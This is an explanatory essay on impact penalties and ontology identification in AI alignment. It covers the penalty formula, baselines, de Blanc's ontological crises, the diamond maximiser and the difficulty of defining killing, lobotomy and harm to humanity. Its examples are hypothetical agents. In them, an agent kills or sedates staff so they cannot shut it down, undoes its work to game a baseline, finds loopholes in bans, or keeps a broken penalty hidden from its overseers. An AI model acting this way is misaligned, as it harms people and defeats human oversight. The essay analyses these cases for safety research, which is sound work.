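# Ontology identification and impact penalties for AI agents

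## What an impact penalty is and what it has to refer to

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world. Researchers proposed it as protection against badly specified tasks, because an agent with a slightly wrong goal does less damage if it also avoids large effects. The designers have to define which changes count, and how heavily, in terms a computer can evaluate. The agent will then apply that definition to its own internal model of the world, which the designers may not understand and the agent may later revise. Ontology identification is the problem of making a goal refer to the intended things whatever model the agent uses.

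*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from goals that sound harmless, such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak agent with the cancer goal would look for compounds that attack tumour cells. A powerful one could also meet the goal by killing the patient, since that destroys every cancer cell in her body. The usual fix is to add prohibitions, first against killing anyone, then against imprisoning people, making them unhappy or taking away their free will. The list has to grow as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can do more things that nobody thought to forbid.

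With a penalty on large effects in general, a designer would not need to list every effect to forbid. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the standard example in its article *Low impact*. An agent ordered to paint all cars pink might release self-replicating machines that paint the cars and then go on replicating. A designer who had never imagined such machines could not have banned them by name, but a working penalty would still apply because they would change the world so much.

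*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward function, the score that a learning agent maximises, into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write, because they have been thinking about the task. They are more likely to get the other part wrong, because it has to cover whatever could go wrong anywhere. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so an impact penalty, which discourages the agent from changing things, is a rough substitute for the part that nobody can write out in full. It is rough because it also penalises changes that people want, such as curing a patient.

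### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's whole objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is the quantity that the agent maximises. The task utility, u, rewards the agent for doing the job its designers gave it. The penalty, R, grows with the agent's impact, and μ is a positive constant that sets how much task utility is needed to offset one unit of impact.

Suppose an agent in a hospital laboratory must find a drug for a disease, and the staff can shut it down. It can wait, run an ordinary trial, kill the staff, or lobotomise them so that they stay alive but no longer interfere. Killing or lobotomising the staff is more likely to complete the task than running the trial, because nobody would then shut the agent down.

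Some invented numbers show what the penalty has to achieve. Let u be 1 if the agent finds the drug and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that waiting never finds it, that the trial finds it with probability 0.90, and that killing or lobotomising the staff raises the probability to 0.98. Without a penalty the agent rejects the trial. Now subtract μR, and set R at 0 for waiting. The agent prefers the trial to killing the staff if

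μ(R for killing − R for the trial) > 0.08

and it prefers the trial to waiting if

μ(R for the trial) < 0.90.

If μ is 0.01, killing and lobotomising must each score more than 8 points of impact above the trial, and the trial must score below 90.

The example also shows why Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound. Since u cannot exceed 1, no plan can beat the trial by more than 0.10 in task utility, and at this value of μ an extra 10 points of impact cancels that gain. They add that performance near the bound should be fairly easy to reach, so that drastic measures have little to add. If u instead counted doses of the drug, without limit, the gain from a plan that would produce enough doses could outweigh any finite amount of impact.

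R has no upper limit, so further damage always increases the penalty. If there were a maximum, an agent that had reached it could cause more harm without any added penalty. But an unbounded penalty can also go wrong. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties, and none on its task. To avoid this, the penalty must not grow faster than the probability of the outcome shrinks.

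Nobody knows the right value of μ in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. They don't think this is especially safe, because the agent might stay idle through a million small reductions and then skip useful work and do something dangerous after the next one. In the laboratory example there may be no good value of μ, because the two inequalities above can both hold only if R is at least about 9 per cent higher for killing than for the trial. The exact figure depends on the invented probabilities, but whether a good μ exists still depends on R, and no value of μ will work if R is the same for killing as for the trial.

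### The baseline

R compares what happens if the agent acts with what would have happened otherwise, so it needs a baseline (the course of events to compare against) and a measure of deviation from it.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent is never turned on as their baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent then compares what it expects given that the signal arrived with what it expects given that it did not.

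Later work mostly uses a null action, written ∅, which counts as doing nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of outputting an empty string. In the laboratory, the null action is waiting. The two baselines are close but not identical because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as Lindner and colleagues point out. Staff who know that an idle machine is watching the bench may work differently from staff with no machine.

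Neither baseline is guaranteed to be safe. An agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it suddenly does nothing. The designer must also decide when the inaction begins. If the baseline is a history in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues retell a case in which an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Restarting the comparison at each step removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to clean up, for instance by closing a door the agent had to open on its way out.

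### What the words in R refer to

When the agent chooses a plan, neither the trial nor the killing has happened. The agent has to predict both, as well as the baseline, and compute R from those predictions. Naiff and Goel therefore say that any account of low impact needs a prediction model in addition to a baseline and a measure of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein state that the agent calculates R itself, using its own machinery for estimating probabilities. They worry that if the agent modifies that machinery, or the software that prepares its inputs, the meaning of a loosely written R could change.

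An agent's world-model is the internal representation it uses to predict the results of its actions. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it contains. One model of the laboratory might contain people, syringes and doors. Another might contain only molecules, and a third only the pixels of a camera image and the regularities among them. All three could predict well enough for the agent to do its work. A practical agent would probably mix levels of description. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an agent that thinks about an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and in terms of atoms for chemistry.

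Suppose R contains the clause "number of staff the agent kills". To evaluate it, a program must find the staff in a predicted future, determine which of them are dead, and determine which of those deaths the agent's action caused. Each word needs a counterpart in the model. If "staff" has none, the program may find nobody to count and return zero, which in a penalty means that no harm occurred.

The Arbital tutorial *Ontology identification* illustrates this with a goal far simpler than sparing people, which is to produce as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms, each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, but a programmer who opens up the agent's model sees ones and zeros and must work out which of them stand for carbon. The programmer could hold graphite and diamond up to the agent's webcam and note which parts of the model respond. That works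 until the agent reorganises the model to run more efficiently, and then the programmer has to search again. The tutorial distinguishes this problem, not knowing how the agent represents diamond, from not knowing what diamond ultimately consists of, which would matter if physics turned out to be wrong about atoms. According to the tutorial, problems with representation can be expected to arise long before any new physics does.

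A commenter on Arbital's article disputes this framing, arguing that picking objects out of a fixed ontology by hand is a dead end even for diamond, and that no serious proposal works that way. The commenter suggests that whatever process first taught the agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new theory of physics, but grants that getting agents to care about things in the outside world at all is a real problem. The disagreement is therefore partly over whether anyone needs to write the definitions. A penalty that names its harms still needs definitions of them, whether people write them or the agent learns them.

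A further difficulty, which diamond mostly lacks, is that killing and lobotomising are value-laden concepts, so their boundaries depend on what people care about as well as on physical facts. Arbital's *Value-laden* compares two side effects of a cancer cure. One raises a thyroid-related hormone by 5 per cent, which the patient would probably not mind. The other raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's emotional life, which most people would call important. An agent could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell which one matters.

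The same applies to the word "person". Suppose that designers teach an agent the word from examples in which Alice and Bob are people, and rocks and shoes are not. The agent then comes across a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope of later revival. By many physical measures the brain is more like a rock than like Alice, and a simple rule that fits all the examples would probably class it with the rocks. Someone anxious not to harm a thinking being would want the agent to presume that the brain is a person. That presumption depends on what people value, which the training examples did not contain.

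### Four responses

One response is to write the definitions, so that R contains formal descriptions of killing, lobotomising and whatever else the agent must not do. Another is to learn the harms from people. A commenter on *Low impact*, for example, proposes giving the agent enough information to predict human judgements. A third is to name no harms and measure how far the agent moves the world from the baseline, either as a physical distance between outcomes or as the amount of information about the future carried by the fact that the agent was switched on. The last is to measure impact with auxiliary utilities, written v, which are utility functions that the agent does not pursue. *Agents detecting agents counterfactual versus influence* compares the expected value of v given some event with its expected value if the event does not occur. Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation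 (AUP) penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of such functions.

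## How a definition fails when the agent's model of the world changes

A definition of harm in an agent's objective needs to keep working as the agent learns. In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a post about impact measures, John Wentworth explains why it might not. An agent that maximises expected utility applies its utility function to variables in its world-model, not to the world itself. If the agent replaces the model, the variables in the definition may no longer exist. The standard test case uses the goal of making diamond instead of avoiding harm.

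### The diamond maximiser

Arbital describes an agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Chemists can define diamond exactly by the way its carbon atoms bond, so the goal seems to raise no questions about human values. Arbital also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, that nothing outside can tamper with its computer, and that no similar agents exist. These assumptions leave the problem of making the word "carbon" in the agent's goal refer to actual carbon atoms.

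AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computer program that could turn its actions into the observations and rewards it receives, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. To make it maximise diamond instead, a programmer would have to find the diamond inside those programs. No general method for this exists, because only the programs' inputs and outputs have a known meaning. One program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world in an unknown format. Another might predict the images from AIXI's webcam by simulating a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation does the predicting. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could seize control of the webcam and feed it pictures.

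Arbital therefore describes a restricted variant, AIXI-atomic, in which every hypothesis is a program that simulates a universe of classical atoms in one fixed format. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. The imagined programmer knows atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so they treat carbon atoms as primitive, with no parts. The count works for any future the agent can consider.

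The definition of diamond stops working as intended when the agent sees evidence of nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis that contains protons as such. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do there.

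Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses would not be enough. If nothing in them counts as a type-6 object, the utility function gives every action there the same score, so those universes have no influence on the agent's choice. Arbital points out that the agent would behave exactly as if it had given them a probability of zero. It could be 99.9999 per cent sure of quantum physics and still choose every action based only on the one-in-a-million chance that quantum physics is wrong.

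The definition lacks a rule for replacing "carbon atom" with "nucleus containing six protons" when the model changes, a step Arbital calls utility rebinding. Arbital suggests restricting the agent to a modelling language in which a program can look up objects and causes. The program could then search each new model for something that fits a description of diamond, such as units bound to four similar units in a tetrahedron, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Either search might return several candidates. The agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but "programmer" is also a term in the old model, so the agent might no longer be able to identify them.

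### A map from new states to old ones

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a candidate formula for utility rebinding in very small models, so the later statement in Arbital's article that nobody has offered one is slightly too strong. De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its utility function refers to the states of a model that it no longer accepts. He considers avoiding the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same in kind when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and sensory inputs are only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

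His own method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U(o)

Here s is a state of the new model, o is a state of the old model, and φ(o|s) is the probability that the map assigns to o given s. The sum runs over all old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action x, and a table A gives the probabilities of each observation in each state. He also looks for a map from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps should let either model approximate the other's predictions. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action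 there, and translates that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly.

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the second gives low probability to things that the first treats as likely. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, his method looks for the maps that minimise

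Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over the actions. (His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which the sizes of the tables don't allow. The version here follows his description in words.) The utility function U appears nowhere in this expression. The method chooses the map that best preserves predictions, and then applies it to the goal.

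De Blanc's one test involves an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. Its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck in several different places, and he kept the best map from ten runs. That map sends each end to the matching end and divides the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would make the new ones worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

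This case is easy because the agent can see the right end of the corridor, so it can match the old goal state to the correct new one from its observations alone. No single observation identifies diamond in the same way, let alone the survival of a person in another room.

De Blanc says that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models, and is not computationally tractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that specific algorithms were premature while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained unsettled. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different values depending on which distribution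 comes first. The formula partly addresses this asymmetry by translating in both directions, but de Blanc gives no argument for choosing this divergence.

### Carbon-14

A larger problem would remain even if the method worked on models of any size. Ordinary carbon, carbon-12, has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The question posed on Arbital is whether a diamond maximiser that has just discovered neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon.

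De Blanc's formula shows what depends on the answer. Let the old model have two states for a crystal, "diamond" with a utility of 1 and "other" with a utility of 0. The new model distinguishes carbon-12 diamond from carbon-14 diamond. Any sensible map sends carbon-12 diamond to "diamond". For carbon-14, a map that matches chemical behaviour gives φ(diamond|carbon-14) = 1, so

U′ = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

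and a map that matches nuclear mass gives φ(diamond|carbon-14) = 0, so

U′ = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.

Suppose that every diamond the agent examined under its old model was made of carbon-12. Both maps then fit the old data perfectly, because they differ only on crystals that the data did not include. New experiments would not decide between them either, because both maps are compatible with any measurement of the mass and bonds of carbon-14, however precise.

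The choice of map can reverse the agent's decisions. If an agent can make either 100 carbon-12 diamonds or 150 carbon-14 diamonds of the same size, it makes the carbon-14 diamonds under the chemical map and the carbon-12 diamonds under the mass map. Setting φ at 0.5 would value the 150 carbon-14 diamonds at 75, so the agent would make the carbon-12 diamonds, but nothing in the data supports 0.5 over any other number.

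De Blanc's optimisation could still favour one of the maps, but for reasons unrelated to what the designer wanted. If the agent cannot weigh things, the two kinds of diamond look the same to it, and the chemical map preserves its predictions. If it has an accurate balance, the old model's prediction for the weight of a carbon-14 diamond will be about 14 per cent too low, which counts against the chemical map. The value of carbon-14 diamonds would then depend on whether the agent could weigh them accurately.

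Arbital also asks whether a chimpanzee is a person, a parallel to the isotope example that more people would care about. Someone who has dealt only with whole human minds can use the word "person" without difficulty. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide whether the word covers a creature with a similar brain but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. They may know all the relevant facts about chimpanzees and still not know how much to care about them. A program that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions settles that question, whether or not its designers noticed it.

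### Refining, regrouping and losing a concept

The discovery of nuclei refines the old model. Each old carbon atom still corresponds to something, which turns out to have parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* illustrates this with heat, which physicists found to be the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake could still value it under the new description. Arbital proposes as a default that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should inherit the value of X. Pärnpuu's master's thesis in philosophy, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), treats such cases as the easiest part of the problem. A bridge law, a statement linking a term of the old theory to a term of the new one, can do the translation. The ordinary cases carry over, though unusual ones such as carbon-14 may remain unsettled.

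Other discoveries don't fit the old categories. If people had valued the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of a chilli pepper as one thing, and then learned that the two are unrelated physical phenomena, they would have to decide whether to value both. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives a more serious example, an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and then comes to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree. His model no longer contains a single "future self". The post suggests that this change in his ontology might reasonably change his values, so that he starts to care about people who are partly him, whose experiences used to mean nothing to him.

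Pärnpuu divides these harder cases into two kinds. In multiple realisability, one category in the old model corresponds to many in the new one. Pain is the usual example, since different patterns of brain activity can produce it in different people and species. An agent that tied "pain" to one pattern would miss the others. It could use behaviour as a clue, but behaviour doesn't reliably show what someone feels. The second kind, incommensurability, is harder. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu argues that "mass" in Newton's theory and "mass" in Einstein's have no logical relation. Neither a bridge law nor more data would then translate one into the other, and the agent would need to understand both theories. This may be too pessimistic about practical goals. Einstein's theory gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's for slow objects, so an approximate map might be enough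 for a goal about furniture or hospital equipment, even if Feyerabend is right about the concepts.

Sometimes nothing in the new model corresponds to the old term. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, which does not exist. Pärnpuu gives two other examples: an agent told to find its owner's sister when the owner has no sister, and a medieval machine built to stop disease by killing witches. Arbital lists three options for someone who valued caloric: give up on warmth, value whatever is most like caloric (perhaps electricity), or return to the liking for warmth that made caloric seem valuable. The third option is the attractive one, but it requires the agent to have some record of what the goal was for.

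De Blanc's map cannot show that an old concept no longer applies. The probabilities φ(o|s) must add up to 1 for every new state, so each new state must correspond to an old state or a mixture of old states, even if the fit is bad. A designer could add an extra old state meaning "none of these", but would still have to choose its utility.

Pärnpuu also describes problems in which the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. An agent that drives people to work to raise economic growth might learn astronomy and find that one car journey makes no measurable difference to the universe. It should ignore the new part of its model. However, an agent that has worked only with letters and then learns about punctuation should use what it has learned. Pärnpuu suggests comparing how well the agent achieves its goal under the old and new models, but concedes that the agent would first have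 to recognise what kind of change had occurred. Social categories such as "person" add a further difficulty because people have changed what those categories include.

In the thesis, Pärnpuu supports this ranking with examples and argument but does not test any system, and accepts that most real cases would mix several kinds of problem. The division is still a useful guard against overconfidence, because a method that handles heat, or a corridor with an extra cell, has not yet been shown to handle pain.

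### When the lost term is the penalty

An agent with the objective U = u − μR can lose the meaning of the task utility u or of the penalty R, and the two failures have very different results. If u loses its referent and takes the same value for every action, only R still varies, so an agent with a working penalty picks the action with the least impact, usually waiting. If u keeps a referent in a few improbable universes, as it did for AIXI-atomic, the agent may do something bizarre. In both cases, its designers have a good chance of noticing, because the agent isn't producing the diamonds they asked for.

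If R takes the same value for every action, the agent maximises u alone. In the laboratory example, killing the staff then scores 0.08 more than the ordinary trial, whether R is zero for every action or 1,000. With R at 1,000 and μ at 0.01, killing scores −9.02, the trial scores −9.10 and waiting scores −10, which is the same order as with no penalty.

Arbital describes how an impact measure could fail in each of these ways. A measure that adds up the movements of atoms would return zero once the agent concluded that the world contains only quarks. A measure that counts how many things an action affects could reach its maximum for every action, because in a detailed enough model even a twitch of the thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on particles across the galaxy. The penalty could also end up applying only in universes the agent considers improbable. If the agent assigned a probability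 of one in a million to universes containing staff in the old sense, killing five people would add 0.000005 expected deaths to R.

Designers would find this hard to detect, because they would also expect a low reading from a well-behaved agent. During training the agent might have a coarse model, in which most actions leave most things alone and the penalty works, and adopt the finer model only later. Arbital warns that the change could come after the agent had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* likewise notes that changes in ontology could go undetected until they cause harm. In a table that Pärnpuu reproduces, Stuart Armstrong gives the highest danger rating to a utility function that has picked up a lot of noise, a change people would struggle to see. He rates a completely scrambled utility function that the agent can still act on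 slightly lower, because people may be able to spot the scrambling.

A desire for consistency would not lead the agent to repair the penalty either. In the heat example, Arbital observes that an agent that no longer cares about warmth at all is as consistent as one that has learned to value kinetic energy. By the same reasoning, an agent that no longer cares about the staff has no internal conflict to resolve.

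A designer could make the program return a huge penalty whenever it fails to find the staff. If that penalty applied to every action, it would be another constant, so the designer would have to exempt the null action. The agent would then take the null action whenever the program couldn't find the staff. This wouldn't help if the program identified the wrong thing as the staff. If it matched "staff" to the signals from their identity badges, for example, it would count the same number of people before and after the agent killed them, and would report no deaths.

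The baseline must also refer to something in the agent's model. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the agent's start signal arrives with the world in which it does not. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post that sets out a similar scheme, acknowledges that the agent must have a good ontology and must locate the signal event in its model, but describes this as much simpler than the problems with other ways of defining the comparison. If the agent mistakenly picked an event that made no difference to anything, its predictions with and without that event would be identical, and R would be zero whatever the agent did.

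## Writing formal definitions of killing and lobotomising

The most direct way to build the penalty R is to name the harms. R rises only when the agent kills or lobotomises somebody, so the agent remains free to do large amounts of good. For example, curing cancer would lower hospital incomes and raise the world's population. Arbital lists both among the effects that a general impact measure should tolerate, and warns that it may be hard to allow them without also allowing disasters. A penalty on killing avoids this difficulty because neither effect changes R.

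Naming the harms also makes it easier to choose μ, the weight on the penalty. In the laboratory example, let R be the expected number of people the agent kills or lobotomises. Suppose the laboratory has five staff and the drug trial carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a single death. For any μ between about 0.016 and 900, the agent then prefers the trial both to killing the staff and to waiting. A designer who aimed for 4 could be wrong by a factor of 200 in either direction and the agent would still choose the trial.

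People can also read a named prohibition and check it. Programmers already use such rules for software agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes work that labels each tool an agent can call with what the tool can do, and then enforces rules about the labels. A rule against tools that delete files is easy to enforce because programmers wrote the list of tools, but it doesn't cover an e-mail in which the agent persuades someone else to delete the files. A rule against killing has to cover such indirect consequences, so it has to apply to the agent's predictions about the world.

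A commenter on the 2018 post *Towards a new impact measure* doubts that any impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do something useful, all at once. Naming specific harms gives up independence from human values, but it might achieve the other two goals, depending on how the harms are defined. We can test these definitions by assuming that ontology identification is already solved for anatomy, so that a program can find every person, heart and nerve cell in the agent's predictions.

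### Killing

A designer might define killing as stopping someone's heart, ending their brain activity, or destroying their body's organisation, especially the fine structure of the brain that stores memories and character. The table applies each definition to five actions an agent might take.

| What the agent does | Heart stops | Brain activity ends | Organisation is lost | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
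| Stops a patient's heart for surgery, then restarts it | Killing | Not killing | Not killing | Not killing |
| Cools a patient until the brain falls silent, operates, then warms them again | Killing | Killing | Not killing | Not killing |
| Destroys someone's brain but keeps the heart beating with a ventilator | Not killing | Killing | Killing | Killing |
| Freezes a healthy person with the brain's structure intact | Killing | Killing | Not killing | Killing |
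| Scans a brain, destroying it, and runs a copy in software | Killing | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed |

The obvious repair is to count an act as killing or lobotomising only if it stops the heart or brain irreversibly. This handles surgery, resuscitation and anaesthesia, but whether a stop is irreversible depends on the available technology. An agent able to revive anyone with an intact brain could stop the hearts of all the staff, keep their bodies cold and never revive them, without doing anything irreversible. The designer could instead ask whether anyone will in fact restart the heart, but then an agent that planned to revive the staff in a thousand years would not have killed them.

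"Brain activity" also needs a definition. Patients in a vegetative state show no sign of awareness, but their brainstems keep them breathing. If a death counts only when the whole brain stops, the agent could destroy everything above the brainstem without being penalised for killing. If loss of awareness is enough, these patients already count as dead, and the agent could stop their breathing without penalty.

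Freezing causes a stranger problem, because a cautious designer may need to count a frozen person as both dead and alive. A designer who wants to protect the staff should count freezing a healthy person as killing, since nobody knows how to revive a frozen body. But the same designer may also want to stop the agent from destroying brains that are already frozen, in case someone learns to revive them later. The designer then has to count a frozen person as dead when judging what the agent has done to them and as alive when judging what it may do next, even though the body is in the same state.

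The software copy is harder still. Some people would say that the patient has survived in a new form, and others that the patient died and left a replica. Both sides could agree about every nerve cell and every line of code, so a more detailed world-model would not settle the dispute.

Even a settled definition of death doesn't give R a value. One formula adds up, over everyone alive now, the change that action a makes to each person's probability of being dead by some time t:

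R = Σ [P(dead by t | a) − P(dead by t | ∅)]

If the penalty R counts extra deaths by time t, it is zero for a slow poison when t is tomorrow, and zero for a massacre when t is 150 years away, because everyone would be dead by then anyway. The designer could count expected years of life lost instead. Killing five people with 40 years left each would then add 200 to R. But a drug that gave a thousand patients one extra year each would subtract 1,000, so the agent could kill the staff, distribute the drug and incur a lower penalty than if it had waited. Adding up only the losses, person by person, prevents this, but it also means that no number of lives saved can offset a life taken. Many people would reject that in the case of a vaccine that saves thousands and kills one person whom the agent could identify in advance.

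### Lobotomising

The prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, is important for planning and initiative. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons performed lobotomies by cutting or destroying connections between it and other parts of the brain, and many patients became passive. Under the simplest definition, the agent lobotomises someone if it cuts those connections.

An agent in the laboratory gains from the surgery only because passive staff won't shut it down. It could get the same result by sedating them, fitting implants that suppress activity in the same brain region, keeping each of them alone in a room until they gave up, or persuading them that interfering was pointless. If each of these methods raises the probability of finding the drug to 0.98, an agent banned from performing the surgery will use one of them instead. Arbital calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked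 neighbour. When designers forbid the best plan, the new best plan is often a similar one that the wording of the ban doesn't cover.

The surgical definition also forbids too much. Surgeons sometimes treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder by destroying a small bundle of fibres that links the frontal lobes to deeper parts of the brain. Patients agree to the operation because they want to be free of their compulsions. A penalty on cutting prefrontal connections would apply to this operation as if it were an attack.

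A designer could define the harm by its result, as any large loss of a person's ability to form and pursue their own aims. That covers the drugs, the implants and probably the isolation, but persuasion remains difficult. A colleague might give a worried technician good reasons to trust the machine, or an agent might wear her down with misleading ones. Both would leave her less inclined to interfere, and both would do it by changing her brain. The definition would have to distinguish good reasons from manipulation.

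"Large" also needs a number. Suppose the penalty applies only when someone loses more than 20 per cent of this ability in a month, measured from their level at the start of that month. An agent that removed 19 per cent of what remained each month would never incur the penalty, and after a year the staff would have about 8 per cent of their original ability left. If losses were instead measured from each person's original level, the agent could still take 19 per cent from everyone on Earth without incurring the penalty. With no threshold, the penalty would apply even if the agent gave someone a sleeping pill.

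Adding "without consent" helps with the patient who wants surgery, but the agent might persuade the person to consent, or ask after the operation, when the person no longer objects to anything. The designer would need to specify that consent must come beforehand, from someone who understands the procedure and is free to refuse, and then define "understands" and "free".

### Humanity

A penalty on killing humanity is hard to define, even though the harm is so extreme. If the penalty applies only when every human dies, an agent can avoid it by leaving one person alive in a locked room. Counting deaths removes that loophole but requires deciding whose deaths count. The definition would have to include or exclude embryos, patients who will never wake, frozen bodies, software copies and distant descendants who have altered their own genes.

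Births are harder to handle. An agent that made everyone infertile would kill nobody and shorten nobody's life, yet after about 120 years there would be no people left. This plan would score zero under both formulas for killing.

The designer might therefore add a penalty for people who would have been born if the agent had taken the null action. Each child develops from one particular egg and sperm, so even a short delay before conception usually produces a different child. Philosophers call the resulting puzzles about harm the non-identity problem. If the penalty depends on which individuals are born, an agent that changes the daily routines of millions of people will have prevented almost everyone in the next few generations from being born and put others in their place. Nearly every action with wide effects, including releasing a cure, would get the same enormous penalty. If the penalty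 depends only on the total population, the agent can kill five people, arrange five extra births and incur no penalty. Either version might also penalise an agent for giving people contraceptives they asked for.

### Why the definitions fail

These definitions fail in more than one way, and better ontology identification would fix only some of the failures. We can identify which ones by imagining a pathologist who reads a complete and accurate plain-language account of what the agent will do.

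Sometimes the pathologist would see immediately that the staff are dead, while a program that tracks their identity badges reports no deaths. The program cannot locate the concept in the agent's world-model. This is the ontology identification problem in the strict sense, which the diamond maximiser also faces with carbon.

In other cases, the boundary of the concept depends on values. Two people could agree on every physical detail of a case involving a frozen body or a software copy and still disagree about whether the agent has killed anyone. Lobotomising raises the same problem, because people can disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives a simpler example, in which a robot can see the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that the scratch is undesirable. Locating the scratch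 in the robot's model would not solve this problem.

The pathologist might also confirm that nobody has died or been lobotomised but still be horrified, for example by mass infertility. In that case the definitions work, but a list covering only death and lobotomy omits a harm. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, points out that it would be trivial to pass the test by penalising exactly the effects it measures. That would not help an agent elsewhere, because there are usually more side effects than anyone can list.

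The trial definitions assumed perfect access to the anatomy in the agent's predictions, so none of their failures came from being unable to locate a heart or a neuron. Ontology identification would therefore not settle the disputed boundaries or add the omitted harms. A participant in *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes a related point about programs that would learn from labelled easy cases to answer questions about harder ones. If there is no true boundary between yes and no, the participant argues, the program has no fact to get right, and it is unclear how anyone could guarantee its safety. A program could memorise the labelled cases and refuse to answer anything else, including questions about frozen staff and copied brains, but that would make the problem trivial.

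The two problems are not fully separate. When an agent replaces its world-model, it may raise boundary questions that nobody had needed to ask, as the discovery of neutrons did for carbon-14. Someone working on the first problem will therefore run into the value-laden one. But "killing" has disputed cases even in people's everyday model of the world, so keeping the agent's ontology fixed would not remove them.

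### Listing what is allowed

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting as a way to deal with omitted harms. Designers list the changes the agent may make and penalise it for all others. Forgetting to list a harmless change only makes the agent less useful, whereas with a list of forbidden changes, forgetting to include a harm permits it. According to Arbital, a list of forbidden effects is also likely to be more fragile than a whitelist when an AI gains the ability to affect new things.

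The agent divides its surroundings into objects and gives each one a probability of belonging to various classes, such as vase, chair or person. It receives a penalty proportional to how much probability its actions shift from one class to another, unless the whitelist allows that change. If an object's probability of being a vase falls from 90 per cent to 10, and its probability of being a pile of shards rises from 10 per cent to 90, the agent is penalised for a shift of 0.8. The designers can build the whitelist by showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. Each entry covers only one direction of change, so an agent allowed to turn shards into a vase is still penalised for breaking one.

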